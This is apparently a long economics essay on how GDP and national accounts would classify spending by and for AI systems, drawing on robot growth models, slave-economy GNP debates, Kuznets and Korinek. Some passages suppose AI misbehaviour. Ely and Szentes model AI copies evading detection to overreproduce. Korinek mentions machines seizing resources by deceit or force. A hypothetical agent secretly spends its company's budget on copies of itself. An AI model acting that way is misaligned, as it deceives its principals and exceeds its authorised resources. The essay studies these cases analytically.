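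Such an economy could double in about a year under 2017 production methods. After allowing for construction delays and poorer ores, Binder gets a doubling time of 1.2 years if equipment runs as hard as it would in an emergency, and nine months if it never stops. An illustrative allowance for human consumption lengthens these to 2.2 and 1.2 years. Even the slowest of the four cases implies growth of about 38% a year. He finds comparable rates for other rich countries.

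Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock at tasks that now cost $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. But an economy cannot double in six weeks by adding robots alone, because they also need factories, power stations and machine tools, which take longer to reproduce. The A in the growth rule has to cover all of that equipment. If machines wore out in proportion to their use instead of their age, Binder's growth rate (before delays) would be about 2.5 percentage points lower under emergency conditions and about 9 points lower at the theoretical maximum.

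Today's economy is far from this. Binder reports that the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. The US economy therefore resembles the version of the robot economy in which people take four-fifths of output and growth is zero. Binder's explanation is that more factories would be useless without workers to staff them. His tables suggest that existing industries could supply one another with nearly everything needed for expansion if labour were no longer scarce, but they do not show a machine economy already growing inside the human one.

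The inputs also include some human consumption. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* points out that if a mining company buys lunch for its workers, the lunch appears in the tables as an input to ore. So do vehicles with driver's cabs and offices for managers. An automated mine would need none of these, so the 2017 tables overstate the inputs that automated production would need.

Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because he expects the prices behind any conversion to change radically. Once every industry was growing at the same rate, GDP measured at any fixed set of prices would grow at that rate too. During the transition, when robot factories grew quickly and restaurants did not, measured GDP growth would depend on which prices statisticians used.

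### What would make owners invest?

Leaving trade aside, GDP equals consumption plus investment at every level of output, however low. The robot economy can have a GDP of 50 with 40 of investment, but the identity doesn't guarantee that anyone will invest 40.

Suppose the owners order only 30 new robots in the first year. People still buy 10 units, so buyers take only 40 of the 50 units the robots can make. If the robots make the other 10 anyway, the unsold goods count as investment in inventories and GDP is still 50. Once firms stop making what they cannot sell, GDP falls to 40 and a fifth of the robots stand idle. The number of robots has still grown to 120. Owners with idle robots may order fewer still. If they end up ordering only the 12 a year that replace worn-out ones, GDP settles at 22, although the robots could make 60.

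Kalecki wrote that Tugan-Baranovsky's mistake was to treat what may happen as what actually happens. In Kalecki's example, capital grows by 4% a year and depreciates by 3%, so owners must invest 7% of capital. If they become a little more cautious and invest 6%, investment falls by a seventh relative to capital. Profits, wages and sales then fall in the same proportion, which makes the owners more cautious again. Kalecki saw no reason why the economy should return to its old path rather than stagnate, with just enough investment to replace what wears out.

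Kalecki was equally critical of Luxemburg. She asked why the capitalist class would expand production with no final market, and he replied that capitalists "do not invest as a class". Each firm invests if it expects a profit, and a firm that sells steel to other steelmakers has as good a reason to produce as a baker does. Bellofiore (2022), in *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki*, interprets Luxemburg's theory as one of too little investment rather than too little consumption, which would bring her closer to Kalecki.

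Kalecki thought investment could be kept high mainly by innovation, because firms that invest now expect an advantage over those that invested earlier. He also pointed to government spending, especially on arms, paid for by borrowing or by taxing capitalists. The national accounts treat such purchases as final uses, so output that households do not want could still count toward GDP if a government bought it.

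Binder also relies on rivalry. Two countries start out equal, and each could grow at his fastest rates. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will have about twice the output of the second after two years. Firms competing for market share face similar pressure. Rivalry is a plausible reason to want more capacity, and there is no obvious point at which countries in an arms race would have enough. But wanting to outgrow its competitors does not ensure that a firm will find customers, and Kalecki's owners were cautious even though they had competitors.

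A single owner could avoid much of this difficulty. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* describes a group of investors who build a fully automated sector that reinvests all its net output internally. Their initial investment affects how soon the sector dominates the economy but not its eventual growth rate. Kalecki's problem arises because separate firms have to sell to one another. A sector that makes its own steel, chips and robots would hardly need to sell anything, though its owners would still have to prefer expanding it to consuming more.

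### Machines that favour machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which production can shift entirely to machines even though no owner wants it to. Firms use hardware and electricity to make output, which can become consumer goods or new hardware. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, but the AI on the machine decides how to divide the output. It makes a set number of new machines, copies itself onto them, and turns the rest of the output into goods for people. Hardware lasts one period, and the supply of electricity is fixed.

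The AI that serves people best makes exactly one replacement for its own machine. Suppose a copying error produces an AI that makes slightly more than one. If buyers can read the code, they can refuse to pay for such machines, and at some market prices the error dies out. But the error spreads if buyers have only an imperfect signal of how many copies a machine made.

Small errors spread because they are hard to detect. For example, suppose a buyer's reading can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with larger mistakes steadily rarer. Buyers then detect a machine that makes 1.01 copies only about once in 200 times. Even if they destroy all the offspring of each machine they detect, such a machine leaves about 1.005 copies on average, so its line grows. Ely and Szentes prove that, however precise the reading, some deviation is small enough to spread. In the only stable outcome, machines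 make nothing but machines. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, the result that competitive markets are efficient under ideal conditions.

The proof requires the probability of a reading error to fall smoothly to zero as the error approaches its maximum size. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the same machine would be detected 5% of the time, and losing its offspring would more than cancel its 1% advantage.

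The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), raised two other objections to an earlier draft. The first was that rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. The 2024 version already includes some of this effect because additional machines must share the same electricity, which limits their number but does not reserve any output for people. The second, more serious objection was that real owners would have a wider choice of contracts with machines than the model allows. Buyers in the model can respond to a suspicious machine only through its price and its electricity.

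GDP in this economy depends heavily on whether the hardware lasts more than a year. In a simple example, 25 machines initially make 2 units each. Of those 50 units, 25 replace the machines and people consume the other 25. After the takeover there are 75 machines, which make only 1 unit each because they share the same electricity, and all 75 units replace machines. If a machine lasts more than a year, it counts as investment. At the original prices, GDP per period then rises from 50 to 75, while NDP falls from 25 to zero. If a machine lasts less than a year, it counts as an intermediate input, and GDP falls from 25 to zero.

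Either way, the growth happens once and then stops because the electricity runs out. Ely and Szentes find that in the final outcome a machine is worth nothing in terms of consumer goods, so GDP at current prices would be zero however long the machines lasted.

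## How were earlier disputes over inputs and consumers settled?

Economic historians have measured US output before the Civil War in two ways. One counts the food and clothing of enslaved people as consumption, like anyone else's. The other counts that food and clothing as inputs, like feed for a mule, and counts growth in the number of enslaved people as investment. Enslaved people were persons, but the second measure treats them as property, as the law did at the time. Writers on AI have drawn on this precedent because it shows that legal status can decide whose consumption counts as final, though it does not show that AI systems resemble enslaved people.

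### Two accounts of a slave economy

The standard figures come from the economic historian Robert Gallman's *Gross National Product in the United States, 1834–1909* (Gallman, 1966). Gross national product (GNP) is GDP plus residents' net income from abroad, and the two totals hardly differed in this period. Gallman relied mainly on the censuses, which recorded farm and factory output for 1839, 1849 and 1859, and used scattered annual data to fill in the years between. His total includes the consumption of all residents, free or enslaved.

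The alternative appears in Richard Sutch's *Gross national product*, a table for 1834 to 1859 in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, under the heading "slave-economy concept". Rhode and Sutch explain the method in *Estimates of National Product Before 1929*. They start from Gallman's total, subtract what enslaved people consumed, and add the value of the increase in their number, which they treat as capital formation. To get an average per person, they divide by the free population only.

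The slave-economy concept changes total GNP only slightly. Rhode and Sutch estimate consumption at $29.45 per enslaved person in 1859, in 1860 prices, or about $116 million for just under 4 million people. According to census figures in an encyclopedia article by the economist Jenny Bourne, the enslaved population grew by about 75,000 a year in the 1850s. She also reports a total market value of $3.1 billion to $3.6 billion, or roughly $800 to $900 a person, so the yearly increase was worth some $60 million to $70 million to owners. By this rough estimate, the concept lowers GNP by about $50 million, a little over 1% of Gallman's $4.2 billion, and raises capital formation from about 14% of GNP to nearly 16%.

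The average changes more. Rhode and Sutch get $146 per free person in 1859, while GNP per head for the whole population was around $130. Their figure is higher because the calculation leaves an eighth of the population out of the denominator, not because anyone was better off.

GNP per head grew by about 1.7% a year whether or not enslaved people were counted. Their share of the population changed only slowly, so leaving them out changed the level of GNP per head but had little effect on its growth rate.

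Another of Gallman's choices did affect measured growth. Early American farmers made goods at home and cleared and fenced their own land, and most of this work never passed through a market. Capital formation in 1834–43 was 9% of GNP when Gallman left this work out and 16% when he included it. By 1899–1908 the share was 28% either way, because such work had become a small part of the economy. Over most of the century, GNP grew 48% a decade without it and 45% with it.

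Rhode and Sutch say the right concept depends on what the figures are for. Gallman's concept suits an index of the well-being of all residents. The slave-economy version suits the study of saving and capital formation, because owners regarded the people they held as part of their wealth.

In *Saving, Capital, and Wealth*, Sutch reports that private saving rose from an average of 15.5% of GNP in 1839–59 to 28.3% in 1869–79. He attributes part of the increase to emancipation, which ended a large form of private wealth without compensating the owners, who then saved more to rebuild what they had lost. The increase is less puzzling if the growth of the enslaved population is counted as saving before the war. Accounts drawn up from the owners' point of view can thus help explain what owners did, though they are a poor guide to how the country as a whole fared.

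The slave-economy concept also had the odd implication that a change in legal status alone would change GNP. Suppose that 4 million enslaved people became free overnight and everyone went on producing and eating exactly as before. Measured GNP would rise by about 1%, because the freed people's food would count as final consumption instead of an input. GNP per head would fall by about a tenth, because they would now count as part of the population.

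Both concepts include the cotton that enslaved people grew and differ only in how they treat what enslaved people consumed. How much enslaved people produced is a separate question. The historian Edward Baptist attributed almost half of US economic activity in 1836 to cotton grown by enslaved people. Gavin Wright rejects this figure in *Production by Enslaved Workers and the US GNP* (Journal of the Civil War Era, 2024) because it mixes inputs with outputs and adds items that are not part of GNP. He cites two recent estimates, one built up from crops and services and the other inferred from the market prices of enslaved people. Both put enslaved people's share of GNP at or slightly below their share of the population.

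### North and South in 1860

The choice of whom to count can reverse a ranking. Easterlin estimated income by region in *Interregional Differences in Per Capita Income, Population, and Total Income, 1840–1950*. The economic historian Stanley Engerman used such estimates to compare the North and South before the Civil War. He calculated income per head for everyone, and then for the free population alone, leaving out the upkeep of enslaved people.

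| Income per head in 1860 | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | $141 | $103 |
| Free population only | $142 | $150 |

Income per person is more than a quarter lower in the South than in the North when everyone counts, but slightly higher when only free people count. The northern figure hardly changes because slavery had almost disappeared there. About a third of the South's population was enslaved, so counting only free people divides nearly the same income among about two-thirds as many people.

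Even the $150 does not describe a typical free Southerner, because it includes the income that owners took from enslaved workers, and Bourne notes that fewer than a quarter of white Southerners held slaves. Anyone using the comparison to judge whether the South was prosperous would first need to know whose prosperity the figure measured.

### What emancipation did to output and costs

None of these measures subtracts the costs borne by workers. In *One Giant Leap*, Hornbeck and Logan (2025) measure economic surplus, which is the value of output minus all the costs of producing it, including uncompensated costs. They find that emancipation brought a large economic gain even though output fell.

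An average enslaved person generated an estimated $60 of labour income in 1860. About $30 of it went on that person's food, clothing and housing, and the owner took the other $30. On free southern farms, labour income averaged $40 per person. Both averages include children. Moving one person from slavery to free work therefore lowered output by $20 a year.

The move also changed costs. Hornbeck and Logan take the cost of free work to be the $40 wage, since people accepted it voluntarily. If slavery cost an enslaved person c dollars a year, the gain from freeing that person is

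(40 − 60) − (40 − c) = c − 60

The first bracket is the change in output and the second is the change in costs. The result then depends on c, which they estimate in several ways.

| Basis for the yearly cost of enslavement | Cost per person | Gain per person | Total gain as a share of 1860 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay needed for gang labour | $100 | $40 | 4% |
| The same, plus payment for all other hours | $180 | $120 | 12% |
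| Value people place on their own lives | $420 | $360 | 35% |

Gang labour was the intense group work that owners imposed, mainly on cotton plantations. After emancipation, landowners who wanted it had to offer roughly two and a half times the ordinary wage, and even then few workers accepted. The largest estimate in the table uses the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from the extra pay people want for taking a small risk of death. If a worker wants 150% more pay for a job with a yearly risk of dying that is one percentage point higher, the implied value is 150 times annual income. For an income of $40, that is $6,000, or $420 a year at 7% interest. Multiplying the gain of $360 by 4 million people gives $1.44 billion.

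Measured farm output in the slave states, however, fell by about a third between 1860 and 1880. Earlier research had attributed the fall mainly to formerly enslaved people working less. Hornbeck and Logan regard it as a sign that output had been too high, because enslavers had forced people to do work that harmed them more than its output was worth.

The evidence that emancipation brought a gain is much stronger than the evidence for the size of that gain. Any cost of enslavement above $60 a year makes the result positive, and the pay that gang labour required exceeds that. But the estimates in the table differ ninefold because of one uncertain number. If Hornbeck and Logan value enslaved people's lives using average national income, $130 instead of $40, the same calculation gives a gain larger than the GDP of 1860. They accept that a value based on small risks taken by free people may overstate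 or understate the cost of enslavement.

The 35% also compares an unpriced gain with GDP to give a sense of scale, and is not growth in GDP. GDP does not subtract the effort of free workers either, so accounts that subtracted all such costs would look very different for every country and period. Hornbeck and Logan include the cost only because enslaved people were persons who bore it. They note in a footnote that other kinds of capital generally do not require considering costs beyond those the owner already bears, such as depreciation.

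### Feed and pet food

Animals raise a milder form of the same accounting question. Under the SNA, a farmer's plough horse is a fixed asset and its hay is intermediate consumption, while a family's cat is not an asset and its food is part of household final consumption.

Suppose a farm buys food worth 1 a year for its sheepdog. The food counts in GDP only through the price of wool and lamb. When the dog grows too old to work, a family in town adopts it and buys the same food. Household consumption rises by 1, and so does GDP if the farm sells as much as before and the family does not cut its other spending.

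The family is the consumer, and it buys the pleasure of keeping a dog, so statisticians could reach this result without deciding whether a dog is a consumer. As with the translator's chatbot, the purpose of the purchase matters as well as the buyer. Food a self-employed shepherd buys for her working dog is a business expense, while food for her pet cat is consumption.

The animals' own interests do not affect the classification either. A farmer who buys softer bedding for a horse has a higher input cost, no matter how much the horse enjoys it, while a family that buys softer bedding for a cat adds to consumption even if the cat never uses it.

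### Kuznets on government and defence

Governments were harder to classify than animals. The economist Simon Kuznets, who led the work on the first official American estimates of national income in the 1930s, doubted that much of what governments do is final output. He explained why in an appendix to a later book, *Appendices and Index to "Capital in the American Economy"* (Kuznets and Jenks, 1961).

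Kuznets held that statisticians can separate final from intermediate products "only if we agree on the ultimate purpose of economic activity". Household food counts as final because we regard eating as an end in itself. Food could instead be regarded as a means of maintaining the supply of human beings "as if they were tools", and Kuznets added that this might be the case in a slave economy. Rhode and Sutch trace the slave-economy concept to this remark. Von Neumann's growth model had already treated all workers' food as an input.

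Kuznets took the purpose of economic activity to be satisfying the wants of a society's members, now and in the future. Household consumption therefore counts as final output, and so do additions to capital, because they provide for later wants. Schools, health services and parks count as services to people. Spending that helps businesses or keeps society stable does not count, because it only makes it possible for other activities to satisfy wants. On this view, most of what an army does is an input to the rest of the economy.

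To apply this principle, Kuznets would have had to sort every item of federal, state and local spending by function. He called the task formidable and thought only an agency with full access to government accounts could do it. In 1929–38, American governments spent $9.9 billion a year on goods and services. He thought between $1.5 billion and $3.5 billion of this might have served consumers directly, and used the $2.1 billion that people paid in direct taxes and fees as a rough stand-in.

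The stand-in stopped working during the war. By 1943 these payments had reached about $18 billion, which would have implied that people were receiving more than eight times as much in government services as in the 1930s. Kuznets therefore set the value of these services from 1941 onward at 3.6% of consumer purchases, the average ratio before the war. He described the original compromise as rather arbitrary and said that the fixed ratio probably overstated the value of the services.

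Kuznets excluded the services of armed forces from final product but counted lasting weapons and bases as capital. He reasoned that a country that already owns them can use its resources for something else. He had to decide which munitions were durable, and his estimate of them for 1943 fell from $53.4 billion in his earlier work to $18.4 billion in the later book. Since 2008 the SNA has followed a similar rule, counting military equipment such as warships and tanks as fixed assets. Unlike Kuznets, it also counts the rest of defence spending as government consumption.

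The US Department of Commerce never adopted Kuznets's general principle and treated government purchases as final regardless of their purpose. His former student John Kendrick later adjusted the old estimates to match the official definition and to include unpaid services from banks. According to Rhode and Sutch, this raised GNP by a fairly steady 3–4% over 1869–1908. The dispute made little difference to measured growth in those decades because government was small and its share of the economy changed little.

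### Removing commuting, police and defence

In 1972 the economists William Nordhaus and James Tobin tried to carry out much of what Kuznets had wanted. In their essay *Is Growth Obsolete?*, they asked whether growth in national product had made Americans better off. They removed spending that they considered either an input to other activities or a regrettable necessity. This included government spending on defence, police, sanitation and road maintenance, and household spending on commuting and some personal business expenses. They argued that no reasonable country buys defence for its own sake, and that nobody would miss it if there were no risk of war.

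They began with net national product, which is GNP minus depreciation. The figures below are in billions of dollars at 1958 prices.

| | 1929 | 1945 | 1947 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net national product | 184 | 333 | 292 | 563 |
| Government spending removed | 7 | 146 | 21 | 63 |
| Household spending removed | 10 | 9 | 11 | 31 |
| Remainder | 167 | 178 | 260 | 469 |

Over the whole period, the removals lowered growth only from 3.2% a year to 2.9%. They made a much larger difference around the end of the Second World War. Between 1945 and 1947, net national product fell by about an eighth as the government stopped buying weapons, but what remained after the removals rose by 46% because factories and workers had gone back to making things for households. The ordinary figures were therefore a misleading guide to how Americans were living.

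Besides removing items from GNP, Nordhaus and Tobin added the value of leisure, at $627 billion in 1965, and of unpaid work such as housework, at $295 billion. After further adjustments, including one for the investment needed to keep up with a growing population, their measure of economic welfare came to $1,241 billion, about twice GNP. This measure had grown by 2.3% a year since 1929.

The additions were far larger than the removals and depended heavily on a debatable choice about how to value leisure. Nordhaus and Tobin's main figures assume that an hour of leisure in 1965 was worth no more in real terms than an hour in 1929. If leisure had instead become more valuable as fast as work became more productive, their measure would have grown considerably faster. They concluded that the growth in the official figures was not a myth.

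### Why the official rules stayed simple

Any purpose test requires statisticians to judge what each purchase is for. A household's petrol receipt, for example, does not show which miles were driven to work, so Nordhaus and Tobin had to assume a fraction. If commuting is an input, it is hard to see why work clothes or a lunch near the office should be final consumption. A strict statistician could even count breakfast as an input, because people cannot work without eating. The accounts would then apply the slave-economy treatment to everyone. Kuznets avoided this by declaring that the purpose of the economy is to satisfy people's wants, which is reasonable, but statisticians cannot observe that purpose in the data.

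A test based on benefit to persons is even harder to apply. Hornbeck and Logan had to put a price on freedom, and their estimates ranged from 4% to 35% of GDP. An official agency could hardly publish a quarterly growth rate with that much room for disagreement, especially when governments use it to set budgets.

It is much easier to establish who owns a product and who bought it. Companies keep records of what they buy, and statisticians in different countries can apply the same rule without first agreeing on what makes life better. They still have to use some judgement about purpose, as the shepherd's two animals show, but they only judge whether a purchase serves a business, not whether the business, the army or the police force does anybody any good.

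A rule based on ownership is simple, but it can be morally objectionable because it relies on the law to determine who is property. American law before the Civil War was openly inconsistent about the status of enslaved people. Bourne cites a Kentucky court that in 1838 called them property and, in the next sentence, human beings with the same passions and affections as the judges. Gallman's accounts avoided the problem by counting the consumption of every human resident, regardless of legal status. That rule was also simple, and a statistician could apply it with a census.

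Simple rules were tolerable partly because the disputed items were usually small or grew roughly in line with everything else. The slave-economy concept changes total GNP by about 1%, and Kendrick's adjustments changed it by 3–4%. During the war, however, defence grew from a minor item to more than two-fifths of net national product and shrank again within a few years, so its classification mattered more than almost anything else in the accounts. Spending by and for machines would be closer to the wartime case if it came to dominate the economy, though it might not shrink again.

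## Could an AI system count as a final consumer?

An AI system could count as a final consumer if statisticians changed the rule on who may consume, but no law or accounting standard treats one that way today. In slides from 2018 and 2019, Korinek showed that an economic model does not need such a rule. He describes humans and machines in the same terms and leaves open whether what a machine takes in is consumption or investment.

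### Humans and machines on the same terms

Economists usually treat humans as agents and machines as objects. Humans consume, supply labour and act on their preferences, while machines take up investment spending, supply capital services and behave as their technology dictates. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, replaces this with one description for both. Humans and machines each absorb resources, which maintain them, improve them or increase their numbers. Each supplies a factor of production, human or machine labour. And each multiplies according to a growth function:

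L′ = G(x) × L

L is the current population, x is what each member absorbs, G is the growth function and L′ is the population in the next period. If each machine absorbs just enough power and repairs to keep the number of machines steady, G equals 1. Korinek calls this amount subsistence. Everything the economy produces goes to one group or the other:

human absorption + machine absorption = output

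Output here is broader than GDP, because it includes the electricity that machines use up within the year.

Korinek notes that absorption can be viewed as either consumption or investment. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, "but the basic economic function is the same." The model needs only a description of how machines behave, not an assumption that they want anything, and Korinek points out that "maximises its utility" and "maximises its growth" are interchangeable descriptions. He also applies the framework to horses, which absorbed resources and worked alongside people for centuries until tractors made them useless on farms.

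In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) applies the idea to the US accounts for the second quarter of 2018, at annual rates. He labels the $13.9 trillion of consumption as human absorption, the $3.6 trillion of investment as machine absorption and the $3.5 trillion of government spending as shared. (These add up to more than the GDP of $20.4 trillion because the United States imported more than it exported.) The figure for machines is crude because it includes new houses, which serve people, and omits most of what AI systems use, which firms record as a running cost. Korinek calls the result a severe under-measurement.

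### How many of each an economy can support

In Korinek's simplest example, humans and machines do interchangeable work, and the economy has a fixed amount of some resource such as land or energy. He asks which combinations of human and machine populations this economy could support indefinitely.

As an illustration, suppose each human and each machine needs 1 unit of output a year, and a machine does six times as much work as a human. With a fixed amount of land, output is 10 times the square root of total work, so each extra unit of work adds less output than the one before.

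| | Humans | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| As many humans as possible | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Machines own part of the land | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| As many machines as possible | 0 | 600 | 600 |

Some machines benefit humans in this economy, because they produce more than they absorb and the surplus feeds more people. This holds only if a machine does at least twice the work of a human. Beyond 120 machines, each extra machine adds less than its own upkeep, so the human population has to shrink. Korinek calls the set of efficient combinations, which here runs from 180 humans and 120 machines to 600 machines alone, a Malthusian frontier. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, renames it the absorption frontier.

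An economy's position on the frontier depends on who controls the resources. In the second row of the table, competitive markets would pay a machine 1 unit, exactly what it needs to keep running. The machines' work earns 120 and the humans' work earns 30. The land earns 150, all of which goes to humans. Korinek writes that humans may own everything, including the machines, or the machines may be "emancipated but broke", free to keep their wages but with no land and nothing left after running costs.

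The two readings describe the same work and resource use but could give very different GDP figures. If humans own the machines and the upkeep is electricity, the 120 is an input and GDP is 180. If the machines are free and statisticians count them as consumers, GDP is 300.

In the third row, 400 machines earn only 0.6 each by working, so they need other income. They can survive if they own 64% of the land. Korinek suggests that machines could acquire resources because they are more productive or more patient than people. They might also take resources outside the market, by outwitting people or by force. Computer viruses already use other people's computers without paying.

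Korinek finds that if machine productivity keeps rising, human wages and population eventually fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds. The first is that machines have no property rights, so humans keep all the income from scarce resources. The second is that machines have no use for the resources needed to make human goods. The third is that human labour remains essential for something machines need. In his model, whether machines can own property can therefore affect human wages and population as well as the accounts.

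Korinek rejects as a fallacy the idea that humans are needed to provide demand for goods, and says that absorbing resources requires neither consciousness nor a soul. On this view, machines could sell to other machines in an economy without people, one "of the machines by the machines for the machines."

This claim is sound, though it assumes that the machines keep spending what they earn, as von Neumann assumed that owners would reinvest. But it does not imply that the economy would have any GDP. If each of the 600 machines used up its unit as electricity and repairs within the year, and the accounts treated the machines as companies, GDP would be zero.

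### The same electricity, counted two ways

Suppose an AI uses electricity worth 20 and supplies services worth 50 to a bakery, which sells bread worth 200 to households. The power company buys no inputs. The AI initially has an owner, but then borrows money from that owner to buy itself and works for the bakery as a self-employed contractor. It spends 20 of its earnings on electricity and pays the other 30 to its former owner as loan instalments. The former owner still buys the same bread as before.

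| Value added | AI as property | AI as worker |
|---|---|---|
| Power company | 20 | 20 |
| AI's owner | 30 | – |
| AI itself | – | 50 |
| Bakery | 150 | 150 |
| GDP | 200 | 220 |

GDP rises by 10%, although the AI does the same work with the same electricity and the bakery bakes the same bread. On the expenditure side, final consumption rises from 200 of bread to 200 of bread plus 20 of electricity.

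Buying itself would not be enough to produce this result. The table also assumes that the AI's electricity counts as final consumption, like a self-employed person's dinner. If statisticians treated the electricity as a business cost instead, like the translator's chatbot, the AI's value added would be 30 and GDP would stay at 200.

The difference matters more if AI systems use more electricity. Suppose rival bakeries start using AI to compete for the same customers, and a year later the AI uses 120 of electricity and charges 150, while bread sales stay at 200. GDP is still 200 if the AI counts as property, but 320 if it counts as a worker and consumer. The second figure is 45% higher than the year before, even though people eat no more bread.

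### Is it only bookkeeping?

*Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, a 2025 post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that the ideas taught in economics textbooks, beginning with the words "labor" and "capital", mislead people about advanced AI. In an argument in the comments, Byrnes compared a growing population of AI systems with a growing population of people. More people buy and make more of nearly everything, and he thought the same would be true of AIs.

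A commenter objected that humans are capable of final consumption, meaning spending with some goal other than making more money later, and asked how an AI would do that. Byrnes replied with two thought experiments. In the first, AIs want films, cars and smartphones, as people do. In the second, they want to complete ambitious projects, such as curing cancer or building galactic-scale paperclip factories. He saw no economic difference between the two. He pointed out that Jeff Bezos spends billions on rockets instead of films, and that the economy would not collapse if everyone had such tastes.

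The commenter answered that final and intermediate use differ in the intention behind the spending, not in the type of goods. People who spend their own money on rockets without expecting a return are consuming. If every listed company did the same, investors would call it a disaster. On this view, AI spending would be final only if AIs had preferences "completely disconnected from those of their human owners". Otherwise it would be part of the owners' finances.

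Byrnes thought this was "just accounting". If food for enslaved people was an intermediate good, he said, replacing slavery with a system that worked the same way under another legal name would make GDP jump overnight without changing anything real. He preferred to ask whether the number of AIs was exploding and what they were doing. He cared whether they were making cancer cures or paperclips only because he would rather live in a world with the cures.

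The commenter's rule fits national accounting only partly. Investment is also a final use, and firms invest because they hope to make money later. The rule works better for separating consumption from production, but even there the accounts do not classify spending by the spender's motive. If Bezos puts money into a rocket company, he is buying a financial asset. The company's research is investment and its fuel is an input, even if he never expects a profit.

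Requiring AIs to have independent aims would also make GDP higher if AI systems ignored their instructions. Suppose two companies each give an agent 10 to spend on computing. One agent uses it for the company's business, and the other secretly uses it to run extra copies of itself. Under the commenter's rule, only the disobedient agent consumes. This is strange, but employees' spending is treated similarly, since a work laptop is an input and a laptop that an employee buys for herself is consumption. Employees, however, buy their own things with their own wages. A company whose agent spent its money on itself would record a higher cost or a lower profit, and a statistician couldn't tell which computing had served the agent.

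The commenter's stronger argument was that a good measure should help predict what the economy will do next. Suppose a machine economy makes 50 units a year beyond its upkeep. It will make more next year if the machines use this surplus to build 50 new machines, but not if they build 50 monuments to themselves. That difference is physical, and Byrnes would need to know about it to forecast how fast AIs will multiply.

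The bakery example has no such difference. Whether the electricity is counted as an input or as consumption, the AI has used it up by the end of the year and next year's output is the same, so Byrnes is right that only the paperwork has changed. His historical comparison overstates the effect, because counting enslaved people's food as consumption changes measured American output before the Civil War by only about 1%. But the effect could be very large if machines used most of what the economy made.

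Counting AIs instead of dollars would also require awkward choices. A company can run one large model or a thousand small ones on the same chips, and can pause and copy them at will, so the number of AIs could rise tenfold while the amount of computing stayed the same. Korinek avoids this problem by measuring both populations in units of effective work, which requires a judgement about how much work each system does. Physical measures such as chips and electricity are easier to defend, but combining them into a total for the whole economy requires prices.

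### Four tests for a consumer

There are four possible tests for whether an AI system is a final consumer. The simplest is legal ownership, since an entity that cannot own money has none of its own to spend. Under the commenter's test, the AI must pursue aims independent of anyone else's. A third test is whether the AI can fare well or badly. The fourth is a practical test of whether counting the AI as a consumer makes the statistics more useful for explaining or predicting what happens.

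One argument for the practical test comes from Korinek's slides, which define agents as constructs of our minds that help us predict events by attributing goals to whatever is acting. By this standard, a statistician can count an AI as a final consumer without settling what it really wants, as long as its purchases are easier to predict from its own budget and past behaviour than from its owner's.

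| | Legal ownership | Independent aims | Capacity for welfare | Useful to count as a consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company agent with a budget | No | Not if it does its job | Unknown | No |
| Foundation run by an AI | The foundation owns, the AI does not | Limited by its charter | Unknown | Mostly not needed |
| AI that owns itself | Yes | Possibly | Unknown | Perhaps, if its spending is large |
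| Emulated human mind | Depends on the law | Yes | Probably, if it is conscious | Yes |

An AI agent with a budget is the easiest case. It spends a company's money on the company's business, much as an employee with a corporate card does, so counting its purchases as the company's leaves nothing out.

A foundation run by an AI is harder to classify, because charities that serve households already have final consumption. If the foundation gives away meals worth 20, statisticians record 20 of consumption by the foundation on behalf of the people who eat them, even if an AI runs it. But the foundation might instead exist to keep an old AI model running, using electricity worth 20 a year. Strictly, it would then serve no household. A shelter for stray dogs doesn't either, except in the sense that people care about the dogs, and statisticians count animal charities' spending as final. If enough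 people cared about the old model, its electricity might enter GDP under the existing rules. The consumers would still be the people who cared about the model, as they are with pets.

The tests can give different results for an AI that owns itself. It might legally hold money but only maximise profit, in which case its electricity would look like any firm's input. It might have aims of its own, such as proving theorems, and spend its profits on them without expecting a return. Or it might suffer when its power ran low, which would matter morally whether or not it could hold money.

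The economist Robin Hanson imagined the last case in *The Age of Em* (2016). An emulation, or "em", is a detailed scan of a particular human brain running on a computer, with that person's memories and personality. Hanson expected that cheap copying would push ems' wages down close to the cost of running them, so they would spend most of their income on hardware, energy and cooling. If the law made them property, nearly all of that spending would count as an input or investment. Yet an em might remember having a body and buying groceries as a consumer the week before, so someone who is sure that a chatbot isn't a consumer could be much less sure about an em.

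Copying makes it hard to count consumers, even among Hanson's ems. An em often makes a copy of itself that does a task for a few hours and then ends. If an em makes a thousand copies for an afternoon, the accounts might record a thousand consumers, or one worker who used the copies as equipment.

The welfare test has the most moral appeal, but a statistical agency could hardly apply it, and GDP does not use it for animals. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that human-like rights require consciousness, that current neural networks are unlikely to have it, and that even a conscious version of today's systems would not have the right kind. But 582 AI researchers, in a survey cited in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), gave a median chance of 25–30% that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. An agency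 could not treat a quarter of AI systems' electricity use as consumption on the basis of such an estimate.

Legal ownership is easy to check, but it is also easy to arrange artificially. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who points out that owners could create AI entities at almost no cost and split their activity among many of them. Zucca is worried that owners would escape liability for harm, but the same practice would distort GDP if owning property were enough to make an AI a consumer. A company could turn each of its agents into a separate entity and have each one buy its own electricity, and the company's power bill would then be counted as final consumption.

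Ownership therefore looks necessary but not sufficient. An AI must be able to hold money before any spending can be recorded under its own name, but an AI that holds money may be no more than a company. A reasonable rule might also require that nobody else is entitled to the AI's income and that the AI regularly spends some of it on things that bring it no income. The agent with a budget and the company's thousand paper entities would fail this rule, and a free em would pass. Statisticians could check both conditions from contracts and transactions, without deciding whether the AI is conscious.

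### Which laws let an AI own anything?

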